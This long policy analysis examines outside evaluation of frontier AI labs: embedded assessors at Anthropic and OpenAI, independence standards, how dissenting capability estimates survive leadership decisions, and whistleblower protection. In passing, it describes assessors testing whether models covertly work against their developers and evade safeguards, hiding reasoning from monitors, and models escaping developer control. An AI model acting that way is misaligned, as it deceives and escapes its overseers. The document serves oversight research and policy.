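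METR's acceleration assessment began well before the embedded programme and was separate from it, as McCandlish wrote in the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat. It is therefore not a test of these terms.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It is in tier 1, so it needs Anthropic's approval to publish, while METR, which lacks SecureBio's expertise, does not. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. That would be an improvement, but in the meantime the prospect gives SecureBio a reason not to upset the company.

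Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it concedes the comparison is imperfect. A bank does not choose its examiners and can't remove them, whereas Anthropic chose to invite METR. Working alongside staff should help evaluators learn things that are never written down, but it could also lead them to see problems the way their hosts do. In the experiments by Moore and colleagues, a few minutes of personal contact did not significantly increase bias, but we can infer little from this about the effect of sharing an office for months.

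### OpenAI's first phase and Altman's pledge

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Assessor | Main task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with pre-approved staff contacts |
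| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only pre-approved models, documents and researchers |
| Goodfire | Analyse the internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR and OpenAI have tentatively agreed on a second assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor models.

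None of these assessors is assigned to estimate what a model can do. The first phase covers alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and safeguards, so it doesn't give outsiders a direct way to check a determination like the one OpenAI made for Astra. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has invited outside teams to test capabilities with their own methods. But a team that tests a model through an ordinary connection, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol, sees much less of the company than an embedded team does.

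OpenAI says the access includes source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, saved versions of models from different stages of training, and discussions with the staff responsible, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each assessor receives some of these, depending on its task. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the training run that OpenAI selected.

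The main restrictions are on assessors' contact with employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seem to be free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Her comments appear in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This would discourage employees from telling Apollo privately that leadership had got an estimate wrong.

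OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It also pointed out that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet, and said it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

Apollo's publication terms are better than those of the summer pilot. It will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Some confirmation is reasonable because employees can be mistaken. But if METR had worked under this rule at Anthropic, it might have needed the company's confirmation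 before publishing what researchers said about using Claude.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, welcomed the agreements because the assessors are credible and nobody had forced OpenAI to sign them. But in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), he concluded that the agreements do not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI linked them to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary safety agreement, without mentioning what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that the company was backing away from the stronger commitment, though he hoped he was wrong.

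He also thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work. He cited a report that Goodfire had turned down a possible purchase by OpenAI for more than $5 billion, which suggests that money is not its main motive. The refusal does not make Goodfire an outside check, because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings.

Mowshowitz is right about the pledge. METR's October proposal, as quoted by Mother Jones, suggests that evaluators should have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, which is a fair standard. OpenAI may come close to this for some materials. But employees can normally talk to colleagues without checking a list, read internal messages and follow a lead beyond their original question. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than what METR had proposed. OpenAI could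 still keep Altman's promise in a later phase.

### A few people inside a large company

METR's acceleration assessment took roughly half a person-year of work. Apollo's six people will spend four months at OpenAI, or about two person-years. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had only six days on site, spread over three visits, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers.

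Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer, though he prefers six to none. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He argues that METR's embedded team will spend most of its time keeping up with the documents and will still leave some unread.

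How much this matters depends on how common the evidence is. If evaluators read a randomly chosen fraction f of a company's documents, and k documents contain signs of a problem, the chance of finding at least one is about

1 − (1 − f)^k.

A team that reads 2% of the documents has an 87% chance of finding a problem that appears in 100 of them. The chance falls to 33% if the problem appears in 20 documents, and to 2% if it appears in only one. A small team would probably notice that researchers across the company were relying heavily on AI, but miss a single memo in which an employee disputed the official estimate.

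Free conversation with employees is especially valuable to a small team of evaluators, because employees can tell them where to look. OpenAI's lists of approved contacts may therefore be a more serious restriction than the limits on documents. A few people with good access may be able to estimate AI research acceleration well, since the estimate depends on a limited number of measurements and records. Making sure that nothing dangerous has happened anywhere in the company would take far more people.

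### Proposed standards for independence

When each developer negotiates its own terms, readers can't easily tell how much trust an outside assessment deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they verify the company's claims continuously, using methods that should work even if it tries to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

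A long and detailed assessment can still fall well short of the highest level. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, but to guard against deception it would have needed ways to confirm that the company's records were complete and accurate.

In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. These demands are modest, but the summer pilot at OpenAI would not have met the one about redactions.

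The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members carry out evaluations, wrote AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for an independent third-party evaluation. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard leaves large loopholes. By his reading, its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Evaluators must disclose ownership by a developer's competitor, but the standard does not expressly bar the competitor from controlling them. Evaluators' donors can also hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

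Bak-Coleman invents a deliberately absurd case to show how these gaps could combine. A man co-founds an AI company in which his father may invest, gives his shares to his sister and leaves to start an evaluation organisation, which his father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. Rules on independence should exclude such an obvious conflict, but this standard does not, if Bak-Coleman reads it correctly. The case is invented, so it is not evidence that any real evaluator has behaved this way.

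Stricter rules could close some of these gaps. For example, evaluators could disclose their donors' investments and wait before taking a job with a developer they had assessed. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments have a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Anthropic requires embedded evaluators to own no shares in the company and to have no financial or operational dependence on it.

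Many of the people who best understand how to train and test advanced models learned this at the companies that build them. Excluding everyone with past ties to those companies could leave evaluators who are independent but miss important problems. Requiring disclosure and a waiting period would keep more of that expertise than a permanent ban.

Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't deal with the influence of future access, which is a harder problem. An evaluator can refuse money and avoid personal ties but still hope for another invitation. Developers could weaken this incentive by agreeing to several assessments in advance and giving up the right to cancel them because of a finding. If a regulator assigned the evaluators, as in the Gujarat trial, the developer's goodwill would matter even less.

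### Model evaluations and compliance audits in law

A model evaluation examines what a model can do or how it behaves, while a compliance audit checks whether a developer has followed the law or its own policy. Laws that mandate outside scrutiny may require either, but only a model evaluation can produce a rival capability estimate.

Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risks, in addition to their own testing. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been evaluated this way, or if they search early and can't find a qualified evaluator. A developer that underestimates its model's capabilities might wrongly rely on the first exception and avoid the evaluation that would have exposed the mistake. Because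 evaluators are scarce, developers could also struggle to find a qualified one.

The code is only useful if "qualified" and "independent" have clear meanings. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* is the report of a workshop that the EU's AI Office held on both requirements.

Illinois's Senate Bill 315 concerns compliance audits, which a developer could pass with a poor capability estimate. An auditor might confirm that Anthropic had surveyed its staff, written its February risk report and obtained the required approval without noticing that the lowest answer on the survey was "under 50%". OpenAI describes its promise under the White House Accord as independent assessment of its "safety controls", a term that doesn't clearly cover capability estimates either.

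If a developer's policy requires staff to send a dissenting estimate to the board, a compliance auditor can check whether the board received it.

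## How a dissenting estimate can survive a leadership decision

An outside team with good access and the right to publish can still lose the argument inside the company, and so can an employee. What happens to their estimate depends on who decides, who can reverse the decision, and what the company has to do while people disagree.

### Who decides at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on a risk report, and the board must approve it only in special cases. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes one such case. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its model adds little danger when competitors are building similar ones, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

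*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a summary from 2023, describes the Trust as five people with no financial interest in Anthropic, who would elect a majority of Anthropic's board within four years. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request a review and to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers, and promised it regular briefings. The Trust can therefore get a second opinion on an estimate it doubts, but none of these powers lets it replace the estimate.

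At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend anything from approving a release to further tests or stronger protections, and leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under the 2025 framework, leadership means the chief executive or someone they designate. Leadership can decide without waiting for the group's advice, so the group can't block a release by withholding it. The board can reverse leadership's decision, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can demand the information it needs to judge that decision. OpenAI may change these rules in its rewrite of the framework.

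| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the case | In-house experts | Evaluation staff, then the Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designated person |
| Who can step in | The board, and the Trust by requesting an outside review | The board, through its Safety and Security Committee |

Both companies also let staff report suspected breaches of their safety policies. In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated policy on such reports that forbids retaliation, adds reporting channels and lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. But an employee who estimates research acceleration at 2.1 when the official figure is 1.9 isn't reporting a violation, because everyone may have followed the policy and still reached the wrong number.

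OpenAI's framework requires the company to keep an internal record of the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. Neither company's policy gives anyone whose estimate is overruled the right to have it published.

### What happens to a lone alarm

Suppose two teams independently judge whether models have crossed a threshold. Each team misses 30% of real crossings and raises a false alarm in 10% of other cases. If the company acts whenever either team raises an alarm, it misses a crossing only when both teams do:

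0.3 × 0.3 = 9%.

False alarms become more common, because the company avoids one only if both teams stay silent:

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%.

If the company acts only when both teams raise an alarm, it misses 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51% of real crossings and has false alarms in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of other cases.

If leadership always dismisses an alarm that only one team has raised, the company is in practice following a rule that misses half of all real crossings, which few companies would put in writing. Hiring a second team then makes the company less likely to notice a crossing than if it had acted on the first team's judgement alone.

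Leadership might dismiss only some lone alarms. Exactly one team raises an alarm in 42% of real crossings and in 18% of other cases. If leadership dismisses a share d of these alarms and can't tell the true ones from the false ones, then

misses = 9% + 42% × d,

false alarms = 1% + 18% × (1 − d).

With d at one half, the company misses 30% of crossings and raises a false alarm in 10% of other cases. One team working alone would have the same error rates, so the second team improves neither.

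Leadership discretion can help if executives are good at telling which alarms are true when only one team raises them. Suppose they dismiss 80% of the false ones but only 20% of the true ones. The company then misses about 17% of crossings and has false alarms in about 5% of other cases, and both rates are lower than a single team's. Executives may know things that neither team does, such as that one test had a fault. But they would need to judge these alarms much better than chance despite having a stake in the answer, and a company has little data to check whether they do.

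Correlated errors make the choice of rule matter less. If the teams' errors have correlation r, both miss the same crossing with probability 0.09 + 0.21r, and both raise the same false alarm with probability 0.01 + 0.09r. With r = 0.5:

| Rule | Misses if errors are unrelated | False alarms if errors are unrelated | Misses if r = 0.5 | False alarms if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One team alone | 30% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
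| Act if either team raises an alarm | 9% | 19% | 19.5% | 14.5% |
| Act only if both do | 51% | 1% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

Acting on either alarm now reduces misses by about 10 percentage points instead of 21. If two teams use the same benchmark scores from the same company, as METR and Anthropic largely did, a rule that protects an alarm raised by only one team will prevent fewer mistakes than we would expect from the number of teams.

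Whether to act on an alarm from only one method also depends on how common crossings are and how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose 20 of 100 models have crossed the threshold. If the two methods' errors are unrelated, acting on either alarm instead of requiring both catches 8.4 more crossings on average but adds 14.4 false alarms. That is worthwhile if missing a crossing is at least 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 5 of the 100 models have crossed, missing a crossing has to be about 8 times as bad. That seems easy to justify for a threshold meant to prevent mass deaths, but less obvious for one meant only as an early warning.

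*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes an October 2026 letter in which 20 House Democrats, citing The New York Times, recount what looks like a dismissed warning. According to the letter, two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The signatories also wrote that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter in August.

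This account is second-hand, and the warning was about monitoring, not about what the models could do. If the account is accurate, the two employees had no trouble reaching the people in charge, but they needed a rule that required those people to do more than listen.

### Dissent on the record: the tubes in Iraq

The simplest way to protect a dissenting estimate is to record it beside the official one. Leadership then cannot claim later that everyone agreed, and readers can see where the evidence is weakest. US intelligence agencies did this in their classified October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, and the result shows that a written dissent may achieve little.

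Iraq had been trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA and most other agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to enrich it for a bomb. The Department of Energy, whose laboratories had much of the government's expertise on centrifuges, judged that the tubes were probably not part of a nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed, and also saw no compelling evidence that Iraq had restarted a full nuclear programme. The classified estimate included these objections and named the agencies that made them.

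A public version followed within days. It mentioned that some specialists believed the tubes were for conventional weapons but didn't name their agencies, so readers could not tell that the doubters included the government's centrifuge experts. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence criticised this omission in its 2004 report on the prewar intelligence for giving the public an incomplete picture of the debate. By then US inspectors had searched Iraq, and they concluded that its production of artillery rockets best explained the tubes.

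The dissenters were right about the tubes, and the process had recorded their view. But most of the agencies disagreed with them, which made the dissent look like a minority opinion rather than the opinion of the best-qualified people. The Department of Energy also weakened its own objection by agreeing, on other grounds, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, so a leader could accept the main conclusion without settling the argument about the tubes.

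A useful record of dissent from a capability estimate would include each dissenter's number, the evidence behind it, and the dissenter's experience with the model. It would also explain what the determination would be if the dissenter were right. A record containing only "some staff disagreed" has much the same fault as the public version of the Iraq estimate. A record that only insiders can read does not inform the public either, as the two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 report showed.

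### Giving critics authority

An organisation can give its critics control over part of the decision. NASA tried this after the shuttle Columbia broke apart in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam insulation had hit the wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but mission managers did not try to get any.

The board that investigated the accident recommended an independent technical authority, a group of engineers who would own the safety requirements and approve any exception to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. A programme manager who was behind schedule couldn't redefine a cracked turbine blade as acceptable, because the technical authority would own that requirement. NASA adopted a version of this and later reorganised it into separate technical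 authorities for engineering, safety and crew health, which worked alongside its programmes.

In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because they worried that more foam could come off the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the agency's administrator, overruled them. The two officials did not try to stop the launch, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely in July.

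One safe flight is almost no evidence of who had judged the risk better, because most flights would have been safe even if the two officials were right. But the disagreement was still useful. Griffin had to overrule the officials openly and take responsibility, and the fallback on the space station reduced the harm a wrong decision could do. For AI developers, the lesson is that someone has to make the final decision, but overruling dissent can have consequences for that person.

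US bank regulators call a similar idea "effective challenge". In 2011 guidance on banks' models, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked for critical analysis by informed, objective people who could get a model changed. They said this required the right incentives, competence and influence. A bank could give reviewers better incentives by separating them from the people who built the model. Reviewers' influence depended on formal authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior management.

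OpenAI's advisory group is probably competent, since its members are leaders from across the company. Its incentives are more doubtful, because its members work for the company that wants to release the model. Its influence depends on leadership accepting its recommendations. An outside evaluator may have better incentives but even less influence.

A review can fail even when the reviewers are nominally independent, as happened at JPMorgan Chase in 2012. One of the bank's trading units was exceeding its risk limit when the bank approved a new model that roughly halved the unit's measured risk. The unit went on to lose more than $6 billion. It had needed a lower number and could push the reviewers to finish. The bank's own inquiry found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because of pressure to approve the model, and that they may have been readier to overlook its flaws.

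A developer could adopt NASA's idea by having one group, which does not control the release schedule, define each threshold and decide on exceptions to it. Leadership could still overrule the group, but only in writing. This would make it harder to change a threshold to fit a result. It would not help much if the group and the product teams relied on the same flawed benchmark.

### What to do while people disagree

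A dispute over a capability estimate can take weeks to settle, and the company has to decide how to handle the model in the meantime. If it carries on as normal, leadership gains from delay, because the model may already be on sale by the time the dissenters prove their case.

Under provisional safeguards, the company acts as if the model has crossed the threshold until the two sides settle the dispute. OpenAI did something close to this with Astra in August 2026, but it did so by choice, after its own tests had raised the doubt. A dissenting estimate from outside would reliably trigger such safeguards only if a rule required the company to adopt them.

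Such a rule also reduces the delay caused by lone alarms. In the example of 100 models, 20 of which have crossed the threshold, two teams with unrelated errors disagree about 22.8 models on average. A three-week hold for each disagreement would add up to about 68 weeks. If the company instead treated every lone alarm as a confirmed crossing and delayed the model by six months, the 14.4 false alarms alone would add about 374 weeks. The reduction depends on resolving each dispute correctly in three weeks, which may be optimistic, because OpenAI took longer than that over Astra.

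Provisional safeguards need to stay in place until someone has answered the objection, because if they expired on a fixed date, leadership could ignore the objection until then. But if any objection can keep them in place indefinitely, one stubborn or mistaken evaluator could stop a harmless product. The company therefore needs someone to decide when the dispute is over, and that person shouldn't be an executive whose estimate is in question.

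### Taking a dispute over leadership's head

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the developer first make a senior employee formally accountable for responding to outside evaluators' findings. If a serious concern remained unresolved, it would go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and then to a government body if these steps failed. The developer would also publish which recommendations it will adopt and report on its progress.

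These steps are a proposal for managing the risks of AI systems inside companies, so nobody has yet tested them on a disputed capability estimate. They do address a gap that CNBC (2026) pointed out in October, when it quoted Anthropic's statement that there were no standards for how embedded evaluators should report what they find.

Reporting a dissenting estimate directly to the board stops executives from filtering it first. This is less useful if the directors lack the time or knowledge to judge a technical dispute, or if they get all their other information from the same executives. To address this, the directors could ask both sides to explain the disagreement in person, or hire their own adviser.

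Staff may also fear using a channel for dissent. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. He claims that this was a pretext and that he was fired for taking security concerns to the board, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports his reply that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. The two sides still disagree about why he was fired, but either account would make a cautious employee hesitate.

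Outside adjudication would take the final judgement away from the company. Anthropic supports something like this in principle, and wrote in the July 2026 version of its policy that its industry recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all relevant developers and determined which safety arguments were adequate. For now, the policy leaves the judgement with Anthropic, which will treat the research threshold as met "if we determine" that it is.

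Lawmakers have started to create organisations that could take on part of this role. CNBC reports that California's governor signed two bills in 2026 on independent verification organisations, which a government would license to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. One sets up a framework for these organisations, and the other creates a register of AI auditors. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, has a similar provision. Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom developed the idea, argues that government oversight is essential because evaluators who depend on the labs for revenue might start approving everything.

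A licensed organisation that checks whether a company meets set criteria won't necessarily settle a dispute about an estimate. It would need a mandate to do so and access to both sides' evidence. It could also be wrong. METR's estimate of acceleration depended heavily on the comparison group, and an adjudicator would also have to choose one, with no better way of finding the true answer. Unlike the developer, though, it would not lose a product launch by choosing the higher figure.

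Notifying a government body would help if the company's board sided with leadership and the danger extended beyond the company. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) already requires large developers to send the state's emergency office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But leadership controls these summaries and can leave out an estimate it has rejected. A stronger rule would require developers to send the dissenting estimate too.

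The government also has to be willing to act. According to CNBC, President Trump praised AI executives in 2026 for their "tremendous self-policing" and indicated he did not want to impede the industry's growth. An agency under such a president might receive a well-argued warning and do nothing. The notice could still be valuable later, because the company could not claim it had never known.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

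All these routes work only if employees are willing to tell someone what they know. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had earlier led an influential paper on monitoring a model's written reasoning, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

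The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account. In September a news site reported that OpenAI's Astra used a new technique that made the model more powerful but its reasoning less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security team called in several employees, including these three, and asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. Investigators found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, in chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research and had worked on the Hugging Face investigation as a contractor for METR.

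OpenAI says it fired the three safety researchers for breaking clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the company does not fire people for raising concerns. They also said that the investigation had uncovered a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" the researchers had published, but they did not describe the breach.

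Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning.

Balesni gave a similar account. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he was told in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking company secrets. He denies leaking any. He told the Journal that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss one proposal with Greenblatt, and that he had removed company secrets from it first.

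Wang said OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said that she had previously needed this access for work and had asked the company to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

OpenAI confirmed that it had not approved Signal for such conversations, but said this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak acknowledged using Signal. An employer can reasonably object to staff discussing confidential work in disappearing messages, because nobody can check them afterwards. Korbak replied that such messages are a basic security practice in the industry.

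OpenAI has not publicly shown that any of the three passed on confidential information, and Greenblatt denies leaking such information to the news site. The researchers have not shown that OpenAI fired them because of their safety work. They had criticised the company, but so had others who kept their jobs, and OpenAI itself had appointed Korbak to work with METR. Both explanations could be partly true, if the company punished a real breach of its rules more harshly because it found the people who committed it troublesome.

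The disagreements were about how transparent models should be and how much outsiders should see. None of the three had publicly disputed a capability estimate. The case still matters for capability estimates because embedded evaluators depend on what staff tell them, and staff who saw a colleague lose his job after talking to evaluators may keep quiet. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their phones. His account is secondhand, and nobody has measured how widespread the fear is. But it could spread even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, because employees don't know exactly what the three did wrong and can't be sure of avoiding it.

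Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to withdraw from its work with METR. OpenAI instead included METR among the assessors it announced in November, but it still restricts some assessors' contact with staff.

In their letter to OpenAI's board and safety bodies, the researchers asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that they worried the company's statements about the firings had discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI's leaders said they agreed with the letter's recommendations. A clear rule would protect both the company and its employees. For example, the company could list the approved ways of talking to an evaluator and the topics that need permission, and promise not to punish anyone for conversations within those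 limits. It could also let staff speak privately to evaluators about any capability estimate, and protect its secrets by controlling what the evaluators may publish.

The House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise that it would not fire employees for sharing safety information. According to Constantin, they also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to fire them. Answers to those questions would do more to settle the case than further statements of principle.

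### Whether the law protects a disagreement

Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that these laws did not help the 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who asked in 2024 for a "right to warn" the public, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Daniel Kokotajlo, who shared such concerns, put nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

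California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to a manager with the right authority, the state's attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly.

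If an employee believes that AI has multiplied the pace of research by 2.1 and leadership has settled on 1.9, a report of that difference alone probably isn't protected. The employee would have to explain how the difference creates a specific danger. The act defines catastrophic risk through harms such as help with making weapons, serious crimes committed by AI systems, or a model escaping its developer's control. Faster research might lead to any of these harms but isn't itself one of them. An employee has a much stronger claim if they have watched a model design a dangerous pathogen after leadership determined that it couldn't.

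The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. Protection is therefore more likely if leadership knew of a higher estimate and published a lower one without a good reason. An honest disagreement about which benchmark to use would normally fall within the exception.

From August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches of the AI Act. The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks. An employee could report that the company had skipped an evaluation or hidden its result. An employee who thinks colleagues did the evaluation properly but misread the result would have more trouble identifying a breach.

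The United States has no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley had tried to pass it quickly in September by seeking unanimous consent in the Senate. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger from AI. This could cover some disputes about dangerous capabilities, but a disagreement over an estimate would still need a link to a danger.

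Securities law may provide another route when a company tells investors how capable its models are. Federal law protects employees from retaliation if they reasonably believe such a statement is fraudulent and report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission. This route matters more now that Anthropic has put its determination about its research threshold in a filing for its share offering. But the employee would again have to allege deception, not just a mistake.

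Even protected employees may have trouble proving why they were dismissed. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in early 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and not for her objections. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost no one could prove retaliation in such a case.

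A developer can give its staff more protection than the law requires. It could write into employment contracts that submitting a dissenting estimate through an agreed channel is never grounds for dismissal. It could also give the reasons for any dismissal of safety staff in writing to the employee and an independent director. If the stated reason is that the employee broke a rule, the director could then check how the company had treated other people who broke it.
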